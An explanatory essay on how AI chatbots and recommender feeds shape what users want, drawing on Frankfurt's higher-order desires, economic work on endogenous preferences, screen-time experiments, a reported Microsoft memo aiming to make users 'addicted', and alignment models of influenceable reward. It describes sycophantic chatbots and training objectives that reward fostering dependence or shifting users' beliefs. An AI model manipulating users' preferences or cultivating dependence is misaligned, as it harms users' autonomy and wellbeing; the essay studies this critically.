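# How AI systems shape what people want, and whether users' higher-order preferences should limit it

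## Wanting something and wanting to want it

Feeds, chatbots and AI companions (chatbots built to act as a friend or partner) can change what their users want. Much of this change is harmless or welcome. For example, a music service can give someone a taste for jazz, which most people would want to keep. But some changes leave people with wants they would rather not have. A preference about one's own preferences is called a higher-order preference, and people who study or build AI systems disagree about how far such preferences should limit what a system does to its users.

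Dana, a hypothetical user, used to phone one of two old friends after a bad day. One evening both were busy, so she told a chatbot about her day instead, and the reply was quick and kind. Six weeks later she prefers the chatbot even when her friends are free. She is not in crisis, and she could probably stop. But it bothers her that she no longer wants to call her friends, and she wishes she did.

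Both halves of Dana's story have real counterparts. In the trial behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), some participants held personal conversations with an AI for 28 days, and the share of them who would pick a human to discuss personal issues fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. That figure doesn't show whether any of them minded the change. Some people do mind. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by users describing their own compulsive chatbot use. For one user, the hardest part was knowing that the companion wasn't real but being too used to it to stop. Because these users chose to post about addiction, the entries are good evidence that people like Dana exist, but they don't show how many there are.

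Dana's preference for the chatbot over the phone is a first-order preference, meaning one about things or activities. Her wish not to have that preference is a higher-order preference, which some authors call a "meta-preference". She may also hold a preference-change preference, which is about how her preferences change. For example, she might be content for experience and good reasons to change them, but object to a company changing them by steering she cannot see. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "preference-change preference" in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, which calls for a new science of preference change.

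Researchers usually infer preferences from what a person does (revealed preference) or ask about them (stated preference). They could infer Dana's first-order preference reasonably well from her chat log, but they couldn't use it to tell her apart from a user who made the same switch and is glad of it.

### The willing, the unwilling and the wanton

The standard account of these levels comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*, Watson 1982). Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. Frankfurt argued that humans can also want to have or lack certain desires.

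Frankfurt then distinguished between two kinds of second-order desire. A physician who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients better, while being determined never to take it. Taking the drug would do nothing to satisfy that second-order desire. Other second-order desires are for a particular desire to be the one that moves the person to act. Frankfurt called these second-order volitions, and held that having them is what makes a creature a person. Dana's wish is a second-order volition, since she would get little from a faint urge to phone her friends if she never acted on it.

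Three drug addicts carry the argument. All have the same physiological condition, and all take the drug.

- The unwilling addict hates the addiction and fights it without success. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he takes sides: he wants the second desire to prevail.
- The wanton may have exactly the same two conflicting desires, but has no stake in which of them wins. A wanton can still be clever, and can deliberate at length about how to get the drug. He never asks whether he wants to be someone who is moved by this craving.
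- The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade.

Frankfurt argues that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted his desire for it to move him. But he still takes it "freely and of his own free will", because he does want that desire to move him.

Dana is only a very mild case of the unwilling addict, because nothing compels her. Frankfurt allowed that adults can be wanton about some things and not others, and a good deal of evening scrolling is probably wanton in his sense, meaning that the person has no view either way about wanting to do it. In those cases, designers have no higher-order preference to respect.

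Higher-order preferences are not necessarily wise. Frankfurt said that a second-order volition need not express a moral judgment, and that people can form one capriciously. People can also have preferences about their second-order preferences, and so on, until a decisive commitment makes further questions pointless. Watson and others objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority over the rest.

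### Guilty pleasures and guilty hatreds

Ashton and Franklin (2022) applied the idea to recommender systems, the algorithms that select the few items a user sees from an enormous stock. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they classify preferences by whether a person likes or dislikes something and how that person feels about having that like or dislike. The film and the exercise below are their examples.

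| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this attitude** | Righteous pleasure: enjoys long calls with friends and is glad to | Righteous hatred: cannot stand flattery and is glad of it |
| **Dislikes having this attitude** | Guilty pleasure: enjoys a film and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself |

Dana's preference for the chatbot over phone calls could be a guilty pleasure or a guilty hatred. The chatbot may have become more attractive to her, or the calls may have become more of a chore. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.) A company that made its chatbot duller would address the first problem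 but might do very little about the second.

Ashton and Franklin point out that people can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it. Many people are embarrassed by their taste in television and fully intend to keep it. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish preferences about one's future preferences, which they call conative preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that use them. They concede that the difference between being embarrassed by a preference and wanting a different one in future seems slight. It matters more to a designer, because someone embarrassed by their taste in television hasn't asked for it to change, while someone who wants to like mushrooms would welcome help.

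They also describe two ways a recommender can go wrong here. It can change someone's preferences in a way the person doesn't want, or it can keep the person stuck in preferences they want to leave. A recipe feed that registered the dislike of mushrooms and never showed another mushroom recipe would be an example of the second, even though it hadn't changed anyone's preferences. Dana both disapproves of her preference and wants it gone.

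How a preference formed is a separate question from whether the person wants to have it. Suppose Dana's friends really are poor listeners and she found this out by fair comparison. She could accept how her preference formed and still wish she didn't have it. Or suppose she is happy with the chatbot until she learns that the company tuned its replies to bring people back. She might then resent how she came to prefer it, even though she still likes the result. Franklin and colleagues hold that a preference can pass the higher-order test and still have an unacceptable origin. They draw on philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal methods interfere with autonomy because people who were unaware of the process cannot correctly understand why they have the preferences it produced. That standard rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's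 own character.

Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated while knowing how it works. They define manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, and so propose that a system ask first. This definition would include a friend who argues Dana out of her chatbot habit unasked, though few would call that manipulation. It could also exclude a training process that arrives at flattery because flattery earns high ratings, since nobody may have deliberately planned it. It is more useful to think of manipulation as bypassing a person's judgment, though definitions differ on whether it must also be hidden.

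### Regret, self-control, goals and appearances

Several things resemble a higher-order preference, and a survey or usage log can easily record one of them instead.

Regret concerns something already done. Dana may regret a two-hour session because she overslept, but not object to wanting such sessions. One person in Shen and colleagues' Reddit collection recalled crying over the time spent on something imaginary, and continuing because it felt good. The writer plainly regretted the time, but it is harder to tell whether they also wanted the desire to go away.

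Weak self-control is a gap between what people resolve to do and what they do. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that teenagers who wrote about Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbot characters, described deleting it in clear moments and reinstalling it when they felt low. Many of them surely also wished they didn't have the craving. But a person can have weak self-control without an unwanted desire, or the desire without the weak self-control. Dana could resolve every night to be asleep by eleven, fail every night, and not mind liking the chatbot. She could also stay off it entirely by willpower and still dislike wanting it.

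Evidence about self-control is therefore indirect evidence about higher-order preferences. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical essay on recommender systems, cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and were still using them in the final weeks. These participants wanted to spend less time on their phones. Brown rather quickly makes the further inference that they also wanted to want that time less, drawing on Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict.

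Long-term goals are harder to distinguish from higher-order preferences. Wanting to have close friends in ten years is still a first-order preference, since it is about friends. When it conflicts with wanting tonight's chat, the higher-order preference is about which of these two first-order preferences should win, and how much to give up for it, as Franklin and colleagues explain. If Dana only cares about keeping her friends, a weekly reminder to phone them might be enough. If she minds wanting the chat, she will still have that complaint after the reminder gets her to call.

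People may also misreport their preferences to look good, and the wording of a question can shift the answer. Someone might tell an interviewer "I'd rather talk to my friends" because it sounds respectable. A rough test is whether the person would still have the wish if nobody else could ever learn of it. Even so, a sincere preference at either level can start with other people's approval. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants it enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse this first-order want.

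### Serving, exploiting and creating wants

Even if Dana's wish is sincere and is about her wants, we still don't know what the chatbot has done to her. It may have served a want she already had, if she always found writing easier than talking. It may have exploited a want she disowns, if she has long tended to withdraw when she is low, dislikes that in herself, and now has a product that makes withdrawing effortless. Or it may have created a new want.

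Experiments can help tell these apart. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the people who chose the challenging one to say that their pick understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but people cited useful advice about equally often whichever chatbot they chose. A short conversation is hardly long enough to create a preference, so most of these people probably had it already. The 28-day trial is better evidence that chatbots can create preferences, because people's preferences changed over the month, mainly among those whose conversations were personal or open-ended.

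If the chatbot only exploits a want Dana already had, measuring her preferences before and after may show no shift, even though she is worse off by her own standards. If it creates a new want, the shift is real and may be welcome. Brown retells the story of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters and Spotify kept recommending a "sapphic" playlist. Whether the feeds created something new in her or uncovered what was already there, a system designed to leave its users unchanged would not have helped her.

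People can also approve of a want that someone else created in them. Frankfurt imagined that another person's "deliberate and calculated work" had turned the willing addict into an addict. He concluded that both may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, so the addict's contentment does not excuse the other person. Ashton and Franklin see a similar possibility in recommender systems, which could shift people's higher-order preferences first, so that people would approve when their ordinary preferences followed.

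Someone who has to judge Dana's chatbot, or design its successor, should first ask whether the way the company earns money or trains the model rewards changing users. They should then check whether using the chatbot changes what people want, compared with what they would have wanted without it. An incentive to change users can have little effect, and a change can be a side effect that nobody profits from, which should be easier to fix.

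The next question is whether users reject the change in what they want, or the existing want that the product exploits. Their behavior alone can't answer this. Brown lists six possible explanations for a user stopping at a video for twelve seconds, including enjoyment, hate-watching and a spouse who had started talking. If users do reject it, someone must decide whether the system must respect that rejection even when they choose otherwise every evening. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak higher-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. If the system must respect the rejection, it has to be turned into a requirement that engineers can implement and an outsider can check.

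## How markets and products change what people want

Companies had commercial reasons to change what people want long before feeds or chatbots existed, and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether that is a problem. Their arguments are useful for judging Dana's chatbot, because sellers can win a customer like her by teaching her a new taste, making the product easier to use, building a habit, or making her feel lonely if she stays away.

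### Wants that production creates

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, objected to the usual defence of ever-rising production, which is that people benefit because they want more goods. He argued that this defence fails if making and selling goods also creates the wants that those goods satisfy. According to Galbraith, this happens passively when one person's purchase makes the neighbours want the same thing, and actively through advertising and salesmanship.

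Galbraith compared economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to fill them. An AI companion would fit the comparison if it made calling friends feel like hard work and then offered comfort for the resulting loneliness. Galbraith's formal conclusion was milder. He held that we can no longer assume that higher production makes people better off, since they may be only as well off as before.

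The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex were innate. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek didn't think his taste for Jane Austen mattered less because he had learned it from others. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and few people object.

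Hayek also doubted that sellers have much control over what people want. They all try to shape wants, but how far any one succeeds depends on its rivals and many other influences, including the example of other consumers. The buyer still chooses among the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine what consumers want.

That concession matters more for chatbots than for cereal advertisements. A cereal advertisement in 1961 was the same for everyone who saw it, and people could see what their neighbours thought of the product. A companion app talks to each user alone and adapts to what they write, so other people's example is less likely to counter its influence. Still, the measured effects fall well short of determining anyone's wants. At the end of the 28-day trial, most participants would still have taken a personal issue to a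 human.

Neither economist asked whether people approve of the wants they have acquired. Dana does not approve, unlike a pupil who is grateful for a taste for poetry.

### Changed tastes or changed costs

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When behaviour changes, they would look for a change in incomes or prices, including non-monetary costs.

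Their main example is music. People produce their own enjoyment of music, using their time and their skill at listening:

$$M_t = M(\text{time}_t, S_t), \qquad S_t = h(M_{t-1}, M_{t-2}, \ldots, E_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the enjoyment someone gets from music in period $t$, $S_t$ is their stock of listening skill, and $E_t$ is education. Stigler and Becker call a stock like $S_t$ "consumption capital". Past listening adds to it, so each unit of enjoyment takes less time. People then consume more of it, even though their underlying taste for music hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction.

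In harmful addiction, past consumption reduces the stock. Heroin users then get less euphoria from the same dose. They end up with less euphoria overall, but if their demand for it hardly falls when it takes more heroin to produce, they use more heroin.

The music example fits Dana's six weeks rather well. She has learned what to type, and the chatbot may have stored details that she would have to explain to a friend. Getting comfort from the chatbot therefore takes less effort than it did at first, while getting it from a phone call may take more if she is out of practice. On this account, her tastes haven't changed, only the effort needed to satisfy them. That leaves it unclear what she is complaining about when she says she no longer wants to call her friends, because she has no new desire to disown. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers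 to judge it by how much it explained.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued instead that markets and other economic institutions change preferences themselves. He counted habits, values and addictions as preferences, along with ordinary tastes. For him, a change counted as a preference change only if it carried over into situations other than the one that produced it. In one experiment he cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. Afterwards, their attitudes had shifted on subjects nobody had mentioned, including abstract values about the individual and society.

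Bowles found five ways in which economic institutions can change what people want. They frame choices, alter people's motivation to do an activity for its own sake, affect which social norms survive, set the tasks people spend their days on, and change how people learn from one another. He warned that the evidence for most of these would not convince a confirmed sceptic. He also thought that, where both had been studied, other influences such as simple exposure and the wish to conform were at least as powerful as advertising. He suggested that most people acquire their preferences much as they acquire an accent.

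Bowles's contrast between a fruit stall and a long-term job is the most useful part of his argument for a designer. A fruit seller and a customer can trade without caring about each other's character. An employment contract can't specify everything a worker should do, so an employer gains from workers having a strong work ethic, and has years to encourage it. Bowles concluded that lasting, loosely specified exchanges give people both a motive and the means to change the other party's preferences. A companion subscription is closer to the job than to the fruit stall. It runs month after month, nobody defines a good conversation in advance, and the company gains if users come to value the kind it offers.

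One could try to settle the question by taking Dana's chatbot away for a month. If she went back to phoning her friends with pleasure, convenience would probably explain most of the change. If she neither phoned them nor wanted to, some effect would have carried over to life without the chatbot, as Bowles requires. Stigler and Becker could still answer that she had lost some of her skill at confiding in people, which made phoning them harder but left her tastes the same. I suspect no experiment on behaviour alone would resolve that dispute, but a designer can act without resolving it, since on both accounts the product changed what Dana would choose.

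### Habit and self-control on the phone

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, kept the idea that using something today raises demand for it tomorrow, and added temptation. In their model, past use builds up a stock of habit:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho(s_t + x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is use in one three-week period, $s_t$ is the stock from earlier periods, and $\rho$ is the share that survives into the next period. A bigger stock makes further use more attractive. People planning ahead value their use at $u_t$, but when the moment comes they act as if it were worth $u_t + \gamma x_t$. The extra term, $\gamma x_t$, represents temptation, which makes them use more than they would have chosen in advance.

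To estimate these quantities, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave an independently chosen random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Most of this group could not lift a limit immediately once they reached it.

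The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for three weeks and 12 minutes less per day for the next three, which is consistent with habit formation. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although people weren't paid to set them. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for another three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they had no trouble with self-control.

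Average use before the experiment was 153 minutes a day. According to the fitted model, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less without self-control problems, and 75 minutes less without habit formation. These figures overlap and can't be added together, because temptation raises use today and some of that increase persists through habit. Without habit formation, removing temptation would reduce use by only about 24 minutes. The 48 minutes are the closer measure of unwanted use, since people would not have chosen them in advance. The 75 minutes can include use people are glad of, because a habit can include things like skills or friendships they have built up.

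*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, stresses how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers early in the pandemic, the surveys walked them through setting limits, and short-form video has grown enormously since. The model also implies that limits should cut use by more as the old habit fades, but in the data their effect shrank slightly. I therefore trust the finding that self-control problems are substantial more than the exact figure of 31%, and I wouldn't apply that figure to chatbots.

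The 2026 brief also distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive in this sense if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, but use it anyway when it is there. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both increase time spent, so a company that tracks only that can't tell which kind it has built.

### Paying for a product and wishing it away

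People can also use a product heavily, with no lapse of self-control, and still wish it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 1,000 students at American colleges in 2023. The study asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and tied their answers to real offers so that they had a reason to answer honestly.

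The students priced three situations. In one, they would leave the platform while everyone else stayed. In another, they would leave after the researchers had offered the other participating students at their university money to leave too. In the last, all participating students would leave together, themselves included. The researchers told them that this mass departure would go ahead if two-thirds of students at their university signed up. The average answers among current users were:

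| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have offers to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit while everyone else on campus stayed, but would pay $24 to have everyone quit, themselves included. These amounts are consistent because the first compares using TikTok with being the only student off it, while the second compares using it with being on a campus where nobody does.

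Suppose a student values a campus without TikTok at zero. Being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth minus $24 to her, since she would pay that much to be rid of it. Being the only one off it is worse by another $55, which makes minus $79. She uses TikTok because minus $24 is better than minus $79. If TikTok began charging $10 for four weeks, she would pay, because she would then be at minus $34, which is still better than being left out. The company's records would show a loyal paying customer, and she would still prefer that the product had never existed. (The arithmetic is rough, because it treats averages as one person and assumes that a mass departure would empty the campus of TikTok.)

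About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform in this sense. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that these users' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The two methods give very different figures for TikTok, so I wouldn't rely on either percentage. But only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, which have no social side, and that contrast is hard to dismiss.

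The sample is a weakness because people willing to leave these platforms may like them less than others do. Bursztyn and colleagues note that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, chose to take part in the deactivation study. Participants in the Instagram survey also put the chance of the mass departure at only about 45%. The researchers think this doubt makes their estimates conservative, because students who thought the departure more likely valued the platform even more negatively.

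A student in this trap can wish for a campus without TikTok and still not reject any of her own desires. She wants to be where her friends are, and she may be entirely happy to want that. Her wish is a first-order preference about what other people do, and if everyone left, it would be satisfied without any change in her desires. Dana, by contrast, objects to her own desire, and she would still object if every other user quit the chatbot. So a survey showing that many users wish a product didn't exist doesn't by itself show that they reject the desires it gave them.

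The same person can have both complaints. Allcott and colleagues point out in their 2026 brief that if one person's overuse draws in friends, the friends may form habits of their own, and each problem then makes the other worse.

Sellers can profit from the trap by making it more unpleasant to go without their product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and those from other iPhones in blue. The colors may sell iPhones by marking out people who don't have one, without making the phones any better to use. UNSW (2026) describes later theoretical work in which people who dislike a platform eventually join because staying away does too much harm to their social lives. The researchers compare this to parties that people would rather skip but feel they must attend once others are going.

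A private chatbot has much less of this pull, because Dana doesn't miss any gossip by staying off it. The pull could grow if her friends started using chatbots too and became harder to reach when she was having a bad evening. A designer should also look for it in group chats with AI characters, shared streaks, and workplaces where colleagues assume that everyone has an assistant.

### How AI assistants earn money

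In late 2026, companies can earn money from AI assistants through subscriptions, usage fees, advertising and affiliate sales, in which the company takes a commission when someone buys a product through the assistant. Many companies combine several of these. Whether a company earns more when people spend more time with its assistant depends a good deal on which of these it uses.

| Source of income | The company earns more when | Does it reward time spent? |
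|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | More people sign up and renew | Only indirectly, because extra conversations cost computing power but a habit helps renewals |
| Usage fees | The model processes more text or does more work | Partly, because long answers and repeated attempts also pay |
| Advertising | People see or click more advertisements | Yes, because longer and more frequent conversations leave room for more advertisements |
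| Affiliate sales | People buy what the assistant suggests | Very little, but it rewards changing what people want to buy |

A flat subscription looks like the safest of these for Dana. If she pays the same each month however much she chats, the company saves money when she phones a friend instead. But people tend to cancel subscriptions they rarely use, so the company still has a reason to keep her coming back. That incentive is stronger if the plan caps usage and heavy users have to upgrade to a more expensive one. A young company may also try to increase daily use even at a loss, because investors value growth.

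Companies that charge by usage are paid mostly for the work their AI does. An agent that spends an hour fixing a spreadsheet while its user is away may earn the company as much as an hour of conversation. The company therefore has little reason to hold users' attention, but some reason to encourage them to hand over tasks they used to do themselves, which may change what they want to do.

An assistant that carries advertising comes under much the same pressure as a feed. The technology writer John Battelle reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was building an advertising platform modelled largely on Instagram's. In *Should AI Be Addictive?*, Battelle (2026) treats the charge of addiction as a stand-in for criticism of the advertising business. This is partly right, but it could mislead a designer into thinking that an assistant without advertisements has no incentive to make people dependent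 on it.

### The Scout memo

Microsoft supplied a counterexample that same month. On 2 June 2026 it announced Scout, an "always-on personal agent" that works inside its Microsoft 365 office software. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed an internal planning document for the product, which Microsoft had been testing on its own staff as ClawPilot. The document listed "Make people addicted" as the first of three phases "from addictive app to agentic platform".

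The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected this two days later in a message to staff, which the news site The Information obtained. He called it "absolutely a non goal" and claimed not to know who was "writing and leaking this nonsense". 404 Media's *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* pointed out that the document named two Microsoft executives as its authors, and that one of them, Omar Shahine, led the Scout project. The document also included a note that they had written it with AI and that a human had verified every sentence. A Microsoft spokesperson said that Scout was for getting tasks done and that the company wanted to give users "more time back", not encourage dependency.

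Advertising is unlikely to explain the plan. Battelle notes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies, and it sells its office software mainly by subscription. The first phase was to grow the number of users and build up the skills and tools that make "people depend on it daily", before turning the app into a platform for agents. This wording suggests that the motive was to keep customers and sell them more, since people who have arranged their working day around a product are unlikely to cancel it and are a ready market for later products. In many workplaces the employer pays for the software, so an employee who dislikes depending on it can't cancel the subscription.

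"Addicted" may have been a loose way of saying "very useful", and the document doesn't prove otherwise. Many people depend on map apps every day, and hardly any of them wish the apps didn't exist. By the digital addiction experiment's definitions, daily dependence shows habit formation, and it becomes addiction only if people also use the product more than they would have chosen in advance. The published excerpts don't describe any feature meant to cause such overuse. They do show that people in charge of a major assistant wrote down dependence as an aim and thought it was "already happening organically".

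Nadella's message is good evidence that Microsoft's leaders don't want to be seen pursuing addiction, and perhaps that they don't want to pursue it. But it leaves open how the company will judge the Scout team. If the team's success depends on how many people use Scout every day, its members will have much the same reason to encourage dependence as before. The model may also learn to encourage dependence if its training rewards daily use.

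## Checking whether the training target rewards changing users

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to increase some measured quantity, called its objective or training target. A feed's objective might be minutes watched, and a chatbot's might be a score based on how people rate its answers. An objective rewards changing users if the system can score higher by altering what they want than by serving what they already want.

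If Dana chats more once phone calls start to feel like a chore, and the objective rewards chats, training will tend to keep whatever behaviour made the calls feel that way, even if nobody intended it. A designer can look for this problem before release by working out which behaviour would score best.

### Longer sessions, less benefit

An objective can fail users even when their wants don't change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform designed only to make its users happy but able to observe only their behavior. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after noticing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

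In their model, each user has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is deliberate, thinks ahead, and decides whether to open the app in the first place. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, system 2 gets to decide whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. The researchers call this "moreishness".
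- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- $\bar{v}$ is the average value to system 2 of an item it still wants.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

A session then has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, the user sees $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. After that, system 1 may keep the user scrolling for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these costs $W$. Adding the phases gives the expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$, as system 2 judges it:

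$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $E[S]$ would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose $W = 1$ and $\bar{v} = 2$. The first two feeds below differ only in how moreish they are. The third is no more moreish than the first, but its content holds system 2's interest for longer.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
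|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly moreish | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 | 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 |
| Strongly moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Mildly moreish, more interesting | 0.2 | about 0.89 | 8.75 + 0.25 = 9 | 8.75 − 0.25 = 8.5 |

Going from the mildly to the strongly moreish feed makes sessions 71% longer and removes nearly four-fifths of the benefit. The platform could also have lengthened sessions to nine items by making its content more interesting, which would have nearly doubled the benefit. It can't distinguish these two changes by session length alone. A browser plug-in built purely to help users would have the same difficulty if it only had data on their behaviour.

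Suppose the platform keeps making the first feed more moreish because engagement keeps rising. When $p$ reaches 5/6, sessions average ten items and the benefit is zero. If $p$ rises further, opening the app would leave the user worse off, so system 2 chooses not to open it, and engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves users with no benefit. More moreish content can also be more enjoyable, and then engagement and benefit may rise together before diverging.

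In this model, a feed exploits fixed wants and doesn't create new ones. The strongly moreish feed succeeds because system 1 already liked such items, and a month of scrolling doesn't change $p$, $q$ or $\bar{v}$. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction because nothing in their model builds up with use the way the stock of habit does in Allcott and colleagues' model. They also assume that system 2's preferences represent what the user really wants. System 2's preference is still first-order because it is about when to stop scrolling, and system 2 may have no preference about wanting to scroll.

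### When the person keeping score can change

To find out whether an objective rewards changing what people want, a designer needs a model in which those wants can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds one by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

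In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, it can:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is now the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person might be in, which include anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state $\theta$, so the same reply could score badly with Dana in the spring and well with her six weeks later. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability of each next state and each next cognitive state, depending on what the system does.

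The definition doesn't settle which version of the person should do the scoring. A recommender trained on engagement settles it by default, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective "real-time reward":

$$U = R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } 0) + R_{\theta_1}(\text{step } 1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(\text{step } H-1)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the user's cognitive state at the first step, $\theta_1$ their state at the next, and so on. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the system adds up its score.

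Their main example is a man called Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob's scores depend on his state when the system acts:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
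| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still hates this sort of thing. It also changes him, so the second exposure scores +100 and brings the total to zero. Doing nothing for two steps would have scored 20, so a system that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone. The third exposure brings the total to 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, and each further step widens the gap by 90 points. After ten steps, the total is 800 with exposure and 100 without it.

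This objective doesn't mention conspiracy theories or Bob's beliefs. The system does well by making him easier to please, and he is sincerely pleased. An engineer who looked only at the later scores would see a user who loves the product.

Carroll and colleagues question whether anyone can add up the scores of a person's earlier and later selves as if they were on the same scale. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should arguably give the first exposure a score well below −100, low enough to outweigh everything that follows. But the later Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new interest, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have measured the values in the table, only that people in each state might plausibly report them.

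The same table of numbers that describes Bob's case also describes one in which many people would approve of the influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. So a designer can study the objective to find out whether it creates an incentive to change users, but not whether the users would reject the change.

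Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best-scoring policy changes that development. This deliberately includes side effects. If the replies that best hold Dana's attention also make her friends seem dull, that counts as an incentive even if her changed view of them does nothing to raise the chatbot's score. The researchers accept that their definition depends on what "doing nothing" means, which can be hard to say for a feed that has to show people something.

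### Planning less far ahead

If exposing Bob only increases the system's reward from the third step onward, an engineer might limit the system to planning two steps ahead. This would work for Bob, but a short horizon also rules out any other influence that takes many steps, including teaching someone a difficult idea.

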